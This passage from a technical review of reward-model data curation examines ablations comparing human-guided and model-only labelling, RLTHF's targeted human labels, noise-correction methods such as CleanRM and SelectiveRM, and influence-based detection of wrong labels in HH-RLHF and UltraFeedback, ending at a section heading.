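Tools seem to help most where there is a fact to check. People without tools scored 6 points below the basic combination of judges and human curation on objective pairs, but only 1 point below it on subjective ones. The gold labels in this test are the verdicts of people with tools, so the table shows how closely each method reproduces those verdicts, including any mistakes the tools introduced. The 93% may also be too high, because the retrieved examples came from the same gold set and Liu and colleagues don't say whether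 they excluded near-copies of the pair in question. In the first row, judges working alone contradicted a quarter of the objective gold labels, which suggests that annotators weren't simply copying models.

### Eight rounds with and without human guidance

In a longer ablation covering all eight rounds of stage 1, Liu and colleagues recurated the pairs from each round without human labels. They accepted the labels that matched the best reward model's predictions and used LLM judges, with no gold examples in their prompts, to decide the rest. The scores are averages over six benchmarks because RewardBench 2 wasn't available yet.

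| | Uncurated | Filtered, with human guidance | Filtered, models only | Filtered and flipped, with human guidance | Filtered and flipped, models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 74.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |

After eight rounds of filtering, the score was 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it, a difference of 4.8 points. When Liu and colleagues also flipped the rejected labels and added those pairs back, the difference grew to 8.5 points (83.0 against 74.5). Filtering by models alone still scored 2.0 points higher than no curation, but for the first six rounds its lead stayed close to the one point it had at the seed stage.

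Removing human guidance made the clearest difference to flipping. With human guidance, flipping raised the score by 3.0 to 5.2 points in every round. Without it, flipping lowered the score in six of the eight rounds and never changed it by more than 0.8 points. One explanation is that the models' rejections were right about half the time, in which case the flipped labels would carry almost no information. Human labels may therefore matter more for deciding which labels to flip than which to drop.

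The models-only version still had some human influence. It reused pairs from the human-guided run, where the gold labels had determined which pairs the pipeline retrieved. It also appears to have used that run's reward models, which Liu and colleagues had selected for accuracy on gold labels. A pipeline with no human labels at any stage might have scored lower.

But the models-only version also used its judges less. They saw only the pairs whose labels the reward model rejected, so they couldn't catch wrong labels that it accepted, while the judges in the human-guided version labelled every retrieved pair. This difference could account for some of the 4.8 points. A fairer test would have the judges label every pair in both versions and remove only the gold labels.

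### More pairs without curation

Extra data didn't make up for the missing curation. In an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs in stage 2, and the resulting reward model was no better than the seed model. With curation, stage 2 produced the largest gains in the pipeline. Human labels could affect stage 2 only through the reward models and judges that had learned from them. A preliminary reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs, outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

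Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and one on all of them combined. The best single dataset, the preference mix for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, averaged 69.4 across seven benchmarks, while the combination averaged 68.9. The difference is too small to show that combining datasets does harm, but the extra pairs didn't help. HelpSteer3, which people labelled without language models, scored 68.2. The datasets differ in size and subject as well as in who labelled them, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of human labels.

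One result in this comparison casts doubt on the overall averages. A dataset of 100,000 votes by visitors to Arena averaged only 61.7, but it had the best score, 69.4, on PPE Preference, a benchmark made from Arena votes. Some of that advantage must come from training and testing on the same kind of data. But the benchmark is also the only one of the seven based entirely on people's votes, and the dataset that predicted those votes best ranked near the bottom overall.

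### The judge panel against the trained reward model

If the judges are good enough, a developer might skip the reward model and use them directly. Liu and colleagues combined all the models from their annotation work into one panel and compared it with their reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists where the labels come from for several of the benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues describe the others.

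| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Judge panel | Reward model, 26 million pairs | Reward model, flipped pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Existing datasets and checkable answers | 93.9 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | LLM judges, checkable answers and people | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by Arena visitors | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | Answer keys | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
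| RMB | GPT-4 ratings checked by people | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors inserted into responses | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | Checkable answers | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

In the headline comparison, the reward model averages 88.6 and the panel 86.0, but the reward model's training data includes the experimental flipped pairs. Without them, the averages are almost equal. With or without those pairs, the reward model scores lower than the panel on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where the task is to find the right answer, and higher on the other five benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the subjectivity of the tasks in those five, but two of them, RewardBench and RM-Bench, also contain maths and code. Another possibility is that a reward model learns from millions of public pairs the conventions such benchmarks use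 to rank responses, while a prompted judge has to guess them.

A panel of judges that averages 86.0 should clean data well, yet reward models trained on data curated by models alone stopped at around 74 or 75. The size of the reward models wasn't the obstacle, because the human-guided run reached 83.0. The panel included later and stronger models than the early judges, which may explain some of the difference. Benchmark pairs may also be clearer than pairs found in the wild, and the models-only run didn't send every pair to its judges. An obvious next experiment is to have the final panel label the stage 1 pairs without human examples. Until someone runs it, a developer in 2026 can't use the 4.8-point gap to estimate how much human labels would add to the work of current judges.

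### How far the scores can be trusted

Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to rerun the whole pipeline with parts removed. They tested removing people, attributes and tools only in the first round, and never ran stage 2 without human guidance. They don't report repeated training runs for any ablation, so the 0.6-point spread between their three annotation sets is the best available guide to chance variation. By that standard, the differences of 2.1 points or more are probably real, the 0.9-point difference from gold examples is plausibly real, and the smaller ones could be noise.

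Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most preference benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels. This isn't a weakness where answers can be checked, but on RMB a reward model can gain points by matching GPT-4's preferences. The ablations report only averages, so they don't show whether human guidance brought the reward models closer to people's preferences or just made them better at finding correct answers. Liu and colleagues compared their finished reward models with human judgements on an internal test set, but didn't include the models-only versions.

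There is some evidence that better benchmark scores carry over to training. When Liu and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when they used Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model. Those chat benchmarks normally rely on LLM judges too, and the experiment again had no version without human labels.

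### Evidence from other groups

No independent group seems to have published a replication of these ablations. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the same study under another title, so it shouldn't count as a second study.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) provides an outside check on the starting point. It reports that Gemma 2 9B scored 66.9 on RM-Bench when trained on Skywork's unmodified seed dataset. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on their curated mixture and got 86.1. On the hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, the seed-trained model scored 42.4, which is below chance. This confirms that the seed data left a strong systematic error. But the curated mixture was also far larger, and the training set-ups may have differed, so the 19-point difference can't be credited to human labels.

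The finished reward model had high average scores on public benchmarks but did badly on a task outside them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on 291 human comparisons of responses that did or didn't use a chatbot's stored memories about the user. The model matched people's choices 52.9% of the time, while always picking the more popular type of response would have scored 55.0%. When it could see the memories, it chose the response that used them in 81.1% of cases, compared with 45.0% for people. When it couldn't, it chose that response in only 19.6% of cases. The sample is small, but the 36-point gap between the model and people is far beyond the margin of error. This is a large systematic error in a situation that the training data probably covered poorly.

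Two other projects did without preference annotators. *WildReward* (2026) took its training signal from users' reactions in real conversations and reports results comparable to or better than those of conventional reward models. Its comparison includes Skywork's older models, however, and users' reactions are still human feedback, so the result is evidence only about doing without annotators. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained an image–text reward model to score a web caption above a deliberately altered copy of it. They used labelled data only to choose which layer of the underlying model to read, and their largest model matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. This works because the altered caption is worse by construction, which is rarely true of two ordinary chatbot answers. Two versions trained on different halves of the data tied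 on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, so equal averages can hide quite different errors.

Whether mixing human and model labels beats either source alone may depend on which pairs people label. Lee and colleagues saw no gain when they mixed the two within one task. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a router to send each pair to either a person or a model, and they report better annotation quality.

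## Experiments that send a small human budget to the likely errors

The router that Miranda and colleagues trained selects in advance the pairs that need a human label. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead had a model label every pair, then searched for the labels that were probably wrong. They report that this matched a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the usual human labels.

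### How RLTHF chooses pairs for people

The method works in rounds:

1. A language model labels every pair, using a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores both responses in each pair.
3. The pipeline ranks the pairs by score gap (chosen minus rejected).
4. It flips the labels at the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model contradicts them most strongly.
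5. People label the next pairs up.
6. The next training set combines the human labels, each repeated several times, with the model's labels from the upper part of the ranking. The pipeline leaves out the doubtful ones and returns to step 2.

The ranking can expose mistakes because the reward model learns the dominant pattern in the labels. If GPT-4o labels most pairs of answers to timetable questions correctly but mislabels one, the reward model will probably give the higher score to the answer GPT-4o rejected.

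Two bends in the ranked gaps set the boundaries. Above the first, the "elbow", the gaps are large and the labels mostly right. If the gap at the elbow is 2, the pipeline flips labels with gaps below −2, and people start labelling at −2 and work upwards. Below the second bend, the "knee", labels are least reliable. The next training set stops some distance above the knee, a margin called the back-off. A wider margin removes more wrong labels but leaves fewer kinds of pair to learn from. Amplification repeats the human labels, usually four times, so that the far more numerous model labels don't outweigh them.

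Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) and TL;DR (the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues). They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the full dataset. The 6% is a share of the full dataset, so it equals 24% of the quarter they used, or about 9,700 labels on HH-RLHF.

### What the targeted labels added

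With GPT-4o as the first labeller, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with 6% human labels, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR with 7%. Training a new reward model on the fully relabelled datasets raised accuracy further, to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

The main baseline used the same number of human labels on random pairs and kept GPT-4o's labels for the rest. On HH-RLHF, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label, which implies that the baseline gained about one point. We would expect a similar gain from random checking, because if a quarter of GPT-4o's labels are wrong, checking 6% of them at random corrects only 1.5% of the dataset.

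But the baseline, as Xu and colleagues describe it, had no amplification or back-off, and their ablation suggests that those steps matter a great deal. The ablation started with labels from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, and ran for five rounds, with people labelling 1% of the full dataset in each.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
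| Targeted human labels, no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Neither targeted labels alone nor cleaning without human labels helped much. The experiments did not test random human labels with amplification and back-off, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs. In a separate test that kept the back-off, removing amplification slowed progress in the early rounds but helped in later ones, so the back-off may account for much of the gain.

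Spreading the human labels over several rounds beat using them all at once by up to 4.2 points. Very small batches had no clear advantage, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two. The choice of first labeller mattered little in the end. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 behind on TL;DR, but with 10% human labels the two were within half a point.

### A yardstick rewritten by a reward model

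Whenever the method required a human label, the researchers took it from the existing dataset instead of asking an annotator. Before the experiments, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped the labels that disagreed with its predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the human ground truth in every experiment.

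After this step, every reference label agrees with one reward model, because the researchers flipped the labels that didn't. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well RLTHF recovers that reward model's preferences. These preferences should be much easier for another reward model to learn than the choices of many different people. If the test labels changed at the same rate and RLTHF's errors were unrelated to the flips, 89.6% accuracy on HH-RLHF would mean agreeing with the original annotators on about 70% of pairs (0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25). The same calculation gives about 73% for TL;DR.

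Xu and colleagues explain that both public datasets contain many wrong labels, and that these gather in the same part of the ranking as the hard pairs RLTHF sends to people. The mistakes would then spread through later rounds. The researchers consider this an unfair penalty, because heavy workloads cause many of the mistakes and RLTHF would reduce the workload. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with annotators. Their explanation also implies a real risk for the method, because it gives people the hardest pairs and then repeats each of their mistakes four times.

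To test whether flipping improved the data, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version of the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
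| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Each test used about 4,000 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Flipping clearly helped on HH-RLHF, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could be chance. The models trained on GPT-4o's labels alone came last, so Claude didn't simply favour machine-made labels. Still, Claude's preferences can't establish that the flipped labels are closer to what people want.

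RLTHF also beat the full set of flipped labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points, about as much as chance could produce. Xu and colleagues attribute this lead to noise in fully human-labelled data, but a reward model had already removed much of the noise from the data in this comparison.

The 6–7% claim still supports the narrower conclusion that a model's labels, plus correct labels for a small share of pairs, can recover most of a standard when it is consistent and a reward model can learn it. It remains untested whether real annotators could label 6% of the pairs and get the result they would have reached by labelling them all. Labelling that 6% would also take more than 6% of the time, because the selected pairs are the difficult ones.

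### CleanRM: correcting the loss with a few clean labels

RLTHF replaces or drops the labels it distrusts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, keep every noisy label and use a small clean set to estimate how far to trust each one. Their labels mark single responses as good or bad, and two error rates describe the noise around each response. The rate μ is the chance that a good response carries the label "bad", and ν is the chance that a bad one carries the label "good". The corrected losses are

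loss for a recorded "good" = [(1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν)

loss for a recorded "bad" = [(1 − μ) × loss if bad − ν × loss if good] / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν are equal, this is the correction that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied with a single flip rate. Here both rates can vary from response to response. As in the earlier example, suppose a good response has a loss of 0.31 under the right label and 1.31 under the wrong one. If μ is 0.3 and ν is 0.1, the corrected losses are −0.19 for a recorded "good" and 1.48 for a recorded "bad". The response gets the right label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.19) + 0.3 × 1.48 = 0.31, the same as with clean labels.

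The error rates μ and ν can't be determined from noisy labels alone. CleanRM trains a small network to predict them for each response, and estimates the true label as (recorded label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν), with "good" counted as 1 and "bad" as 0. It then matches the noisy responses to the clean ones by optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is larger when the texts differ or when the estimated label differs from the clean one. Training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total. If annotators often marked blunt medical answers as bad, but similar answers in the clean set are labelled good, the network should learn a high μ for such answers.

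Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average if the estimated rates are the true ones and μ + ν is below 1 everywhere. The second condition means that a "good" label must be more likely for a good response than for a bad one. The guarantee does not apply where this is reversed, as with the pairs whose labels were reversed 70% of the time. The proof that the estimates approach the true rates also requires both good and bad clean examples close to every kind of response, and a small clean set may have none for rare subjects.

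The experiments used 5% clean labels and compared CleanRM with 20 other methods for handling noise. The table gives R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that each reward model explains. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
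| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM has the highest R² on all three datasets, but much of the gain over no correction is possible without any clean labels. Several other methods beat it on every dataset when measured by mean absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight. An ablation supports the central idea of varying the error rates, since using one rate for all responses lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. More clean labels helped when the noise was heavy but made almost no difference when only 5% of labels were wrong.

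Pan and colleagues generated the label noise themselves, using a reward model trained on the clean data to decide which labels were more likely to flip. A similar model can learn the patterns in such noise, but human errors may be less regular. The "clean" labels came straight from the datasets. In UltraFeedback these are GPT-4's scores, so the result on that dataset measures how well CleanRM recovers GPT-4's judgments. They leave pairs of responses for future work.

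Weak supervision, an older idea, combines a few good labels with many poor ones. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, wrote simple rules that favour, for example, longer responses or those with fewer offensive words, then used a small labelled set to weight the rules. The combined rules picked the human choice on only 53% of HH-RLHF pairs. At that error rate, by the formula n(1 − 2ε)², a thousand such labels are worth about four clean ones. Adding 1,051 weak labels to 1,448 human labels raised the reward model's score from 53.1 to 54.1, but with 7,236 human labels or more they didn't help. On the small MT-Bench dataset, where the length rule alone was right almost 70% of the time, weak labels raised the score from 71.2 to 78.2. Rules like these also build systematic errors into the data. For a question about when Nebraska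 joined the union, the combined rules preferred the response "What year?" to one that gave the correct year, 1867.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Most recent methods look for the pairs where another label would teach the model most, but they choose those pairs differently. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, because their labels are hardest to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because earlier work found that such pairs train language models well. It reports matching or beating fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. Liu and colleagues used a third rule in Skywork's pipeline, retrieving pairs that resembled the reward model's failures.

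Uncertain cases often go to another model instead of a human expert. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger judge during reinforcement learning and immediately uses the verdicts to update the language model. This reduces the number of expensive judge calls, but it includes human judgement only to the extent that the judge already reflects it.

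Random selection has proved a strong competitor. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing pairs to label while training models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on their own fresh responses. One picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, and the other picked pairs at random. The first method brought no consistent gain in win rate over random selection, whether the labels came from a small reward model, one from Skywork or GPT-5, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

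Selection did help one fragile model. Gemma-2B's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points when it trained on random harmlessness pairs from two of the labellers, because some runs collapsed. Its accuracy hardly changed when it trained on selected pairs. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and used no human annotators, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from sending hard pairs to experts. But it does mean that any such method needs a random baseline with the same budget and training steps, which RLTHF lacked.

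### Errors that models make with confidence

Selection by uncertainty, like a confidence threshold in self-training, fails when the model gives its wrong answers high confidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites several studies that found LLM judges badly overconfident when developers read their confidence from next-word probabilities. Asking the judge how confident it is may be no better. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked gpt-5.6-terra to predict the rolls of 500 imaginary three-sided dice from short descriptions. The judge's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die's bias, but 15 when it had strong hints and its predictions were almost exactly right. Across all the dice, confidence was slightly higher where the error was larger, and sending the least confident cases for checking did no better than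 choosing cases at random.

Low confidence can also reflect honest disagreement among people, which another label won't resolve. Lail, who works for an AI-evaluation company, tried to separate this disagreement from the judge's own ignorance on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Choosing items by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when choosing by total uncertainty. But the simpler method of choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3. Neither of Lail's tasks involved preference pairs.

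RLTHF looks for labels that break the model's own pattern, rather than relying on the model's confidence. This works only if the model is sometimes right. If GPT-4o mislabels 700 of 1,000 pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the 300 correct labels fall to the bottom of the ranking, as in score-gap filtering. The pipeline flips the lowest of them, making them wrong too. People confirm some of the others, and with amplification those labels might be enough to reverse the pattern in the next round. If GPT-4o mislabels all 1,000, no label breaks the pattern, and the pairs will probably never reach a person. Schemes that use the model's confidence to divide rating work between people and models have the same weakness.

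Statistical guarantees limit the number of such errors but don't show where they are. *SCOPE* (2026) has a judge compare each pair in both orders and lets it abstain when the combined answer is uncertain. It keeps the error rate among accepted judgements at or below a chosen level, provided that new pairs resemble the labelled ones used for calibration. With a limit of 10%, 10,000 accepted judgements could still include 1,000 wrong ones that all favour long answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, point out that earlier guarantees also assumed that higher confidence means less disagreement with people. They first narrow several responses to a shortlist likely to contain the human favourite, then let the judge choose or abstain.

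*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) spends part of the budget on confident labels. A model answers each maths or physics question eight times, and its most frequent answer becomes the chosen response. An expert checks questions with little agreement, as well as some with high agreement that the model represents very differently from questions it has already answered correctly. Between 83% and 87% of the confident labels picked this way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the researchers picked the least consistent of the confident labels. The "expert" was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, and "confident" could mean that only about half of the eight answers agreed. Picking labels by their distance from verified examples may work less well for taste or tact, where a model can make the same mistake on very familiar questions.

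A developer can check random pairs without a theory of where the errors are. For a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault, the number of random pairs needed is about 3 divided by the fault's share of the dataset. That is about 43 pairs for the 700 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, and 600 for a fault that affects one pair in 200. RLTHF includes a small check of this kind, where people look at fewer than one pair in a thousand, taken from the labels the reward model supports most strongly. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs, which is enough to reveal a badly misunderstood task but likely to miss a rare fault.

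Random pairs also give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, which targeted pairs can't provide because they over-represent difficult cases. If random labels are about as useful for training as Oh and colleagues found, reserving part of the budget for them sacrifices little training value. A developer with 10,000 human labels could use 1,000 on random pairs and expect to see about ten examples of a fault that affects 1% of the data, which may be enough for a person to notice what they have in common.

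## Experiments in cleaning preference data already collected

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, contains some labels that almost anyone would call wrong. In one pair, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving. The annotator preferred a response that suggests trying to drive first as a test over one that recommends a bus or an Uber. Developers who download a finished dataset have to search the labels for mistakes themselves, mostly with models, because they can't ask the annotator to look again.

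### Faults in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, published that example after searching HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. A small model selected 8,500 suspicious training pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each one with a similar pair from the dataset. Gemini flagged 3,873 labels as wrong. In some cases the annotator had preferred dangerous advice, invented facts or a response that stopped mid-sentence. Other cases were closer to matters of taste, such as a preachy tone or an unnecessary question. The researchers didn't ask people to check the labels Gemini flagged or those it passed.

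Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary with the method. When Gemini examined random training pairs, it marked the label as wrong in 14.9% of one sample and 19.7% of another. The reward model used to prepare RLTHF's reference labels disagreed with 25% of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier confidently contradicts, flagged 39% of HH-RLHF.

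The 39% is a share of 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so Cleanlab apparently treated each response as a separate example labelled good or bad. A rejected response can still be good, so many of the flagged items may not involve a wrong preference. Pan and colleagues don't report a human check of them.

Cleanlab flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. A classifier can probably learn one model's labelling patterns more easily than those of many annotators, so the low figure may reflect the labels' consistency more than their accuracy.

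In 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that made data-labelling software, found UltraFeedback's best-known fault by reading the data. They sorted the responses by overall score and noticed poor ones at the top. The dataset gave these responses 10 out of 10, although GPT-4's written critiques of them were very negative. Developers who built pairs by choosing the response with the highest overall score had therefore marked some of the worst responses as chosen. Argilla's version of the dataset replaces the overall score with the average of GPT-4's four ratings. The fault was in the recorded scores, and anyone could confirm it by comparing a critique with its score.

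### Committees and score gaps

In committee voting, several existing reward models score both responses in each pair, and each model votes for the response it scores higher. The developer drops or flips a label if enough models vote against it. A stricter threshold rejects fewer correct labels but misses more wrong ones. Suppose 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and three reward models are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If rejecting a label takes all three votes, the committee catches 128 wrong labels and rejects 6 correct ones. If it takes two, the committee catches 224 but also rejects 78 correct ones. A strict threshold is therefore safer for flipping, because flipping a correct label adds an error.

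The strict threshold protects correct labels only if the committee members make different mistakes. If the three models always made the same mistakes, they would reject 150 correct labels under either rule.

Song and colleagues tested a committee of three LLM judges on about 450 pairs from the HH-RLHF test set that a filter had flagged as unusual. Gemini 3.1 Pro found an error in 38% of the pairs, Llama 4 Maverick in 35% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25%. Any two judges agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, compared with the 54% to 57% expected by chance at those error rates. All three agreed on 48%, compared with 33% by chance. Gemini by itself found 191 wrong labels, while at least two judges agreed on 118 and all three on 38. Agreement may be higher on ordinary pairs, but the choice of judge would still substantially change which labels a developer corrected in the test set.

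Score-gap filtering needs no outside committee, because the developer trains the reward models on the dataset itself. Song and colleagues tested this approach indirectly. DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the implied score gap, so ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss also ranks them from lowest to highest gap. About halfway through a training run, a label that Gemini had called wrong had a 70.6% chance of ranking as more suspicious than one it hadn't. The figure was 65.7% for their own method, which doesn't need a training run, and would be 50% for random ranking. The score gap was the better detector, but it only became available after the model had trained on many of the wrong labels.

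Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different datasets, models and kinds of error. PrefCleanBench, the benchmark introduced in *Clean First, Align Later*, tests 13 cleaning methods under a common protocol. It varies the dataset, the model and the training algorithm, so a method can't look good merely because it suits one combination. A common protocol matters because the gains from cleaning are often so small that an unrelated change in training can hide them.

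### Correcting for wrong labels during training

A developer can also leave the dataset as it is and reduce the influence of suspicious labels while the reward model trains. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, does this with optimal transport, the matching technique that CleanRM also uses, but it needs no clean labels. It works on single responses with a good or bad label, and repeats these steps throughout training:

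1. The reward model predicts a label for every response in the batch.
2. The method calculates the cost of matching each recorded label with each prediction. The cost is low when the two texts are similar and the label and prediction agree.
3. It finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the batch, for example 80%, and leaves the rest unmatched.
4. The reward model learns from the matched labels and ignores the others.

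Suppose an annotator marked a good medical answer as bad, and the reward model predicts "good" for that answer and for others like it. Any prediction that matches the annotator's label would have to come from a very different text, so the method will probably leave this example out.

Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with 15 other methods on three datasets after reversing some of the training labels. The table shows each reward model's R² on the unaltered test labels.

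| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Best method that estimates error rates | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| Best earlier method of any kind | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

All 16 methods beat training without correction, and SelectiveRM's lead over the next best is small. The trained reward models also helped in reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

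These results are hard to transfer to HH-RLHF. SelectiveRM works best when the share it matches is close to the share of correct labels, which the researchers knew because they added the errors themselves. For HH-RLHF, the estimates above would justify matching anything from about 60% to 85% of the data. The researchers also chose their three datasets partly because Cleanlab had flagged few labels in them, so the experiments leave out the human-labelled datasets that seem to need cleaning most.

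SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the surrounding data better than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues concede that this may not hold when errors follow a regular pattern. A consistent preference for long wrong answers could therefore mislead SelectiveRM, as it does score-gap filters.

### Tracing the influence of single examples

Influence methods estimate how one training example changes a model's behaviour on other examples. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without that example, but doing this for every pair would take too much compute. TracIn uses less compute by comparing gradients. If the update from a training pair points in the same direction as the update from a set of trusted pairs, learning from that pair should lower the loss on the trusted ones. Influence functions and TRAK also estimate the effect from gradients, with further approximations.

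Song and colleagues avoid training altogether by putting examples in a prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. For each pair, an embedding model finds the 15 pairs with the most similar conversations.
2. Qwen3.5-9B reads the pair and gives a probability for the response that the annotator chose.
3. Qwen reads the pair again 15 times, each time after seeing one of the similar pairs with its label.
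4. The method averages the changes in log probability and compares the result with the same figure for the similar pairs.
5. It flags pairs with an unusually low or high result.

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after one similar pair, the change is log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. A large average fall suggests that the label contradicts how annotators labelled similar conversations. A large rise is also suspicious, because it mostly occurs when Qwen initially gave the label a very low probability. Gemini then compares each flagged pair with the similar pair that lowered its probability most.

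Gemini found fault with 32.4% of the flagged labels, compared with 14.9% of random ones. The search took about 10 hours on one A100 chip and 8,500 calls to Gemini. But if 14.9% of all the training labels would fail the same check, the training set has about 24,000 suspected errors, and this search found roughly a sixth of them. Some developers may now consider it worthwhile to have Gemini check every pair, which would take 19 times as many calls but find far more of the suspected errors.

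The direction of influence mattered on HH-RLHF. When Song and colleagues instead looked for pairs that had an unusual effect on Qwen's predictions for similar pairs, Gemini faulted 18% to 19% of them, no more than in a random sample. Looking for effects on other examples did work on HelpSteer2, where people had rated single responses. There, the researchers looked for top-rated responses that made other top-rated responses less likely. Gemini confirmed inconsistencies in 18 of 70 comparisons between these responses and similar but low-rated ones, compared with 4 of 70 random comparisons. In one inconsistent pair, an annotator had given full marks to a list of citations that the researchers couldn't verify, while a similar response with invented statistics had received 1 out of 4.

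Selecting pairs by influence can also distort a dataset. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on 155,577 votes from Arena and tested them on science, maths and coding pairs with more reliable labels. A model trained on all the votes had a test loss of about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from guessing. Keeping only the 90% of votes ranked best by each influence method lowered the loss to 0.643 with TracIn, 0.627 with influence functions and 0.619 with TRAK.

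Keeping only the best 10% raised the loss to between 1.02 and 1.76, much worse than guessing. Voters had preferred the shorter response in 40% of pairs in the full dataset, but in 81% of the pairs in the 10% that TracIn kept. Driss and colleagues don't claim that this imbalance caused the higher loss, but a reward model trained on such data could easily learn to prefer short answers. Length is easy to check before training, and developers should compare it before and after any filter that removes a large share of the pairs.

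### Deleting or flipping suspected errors

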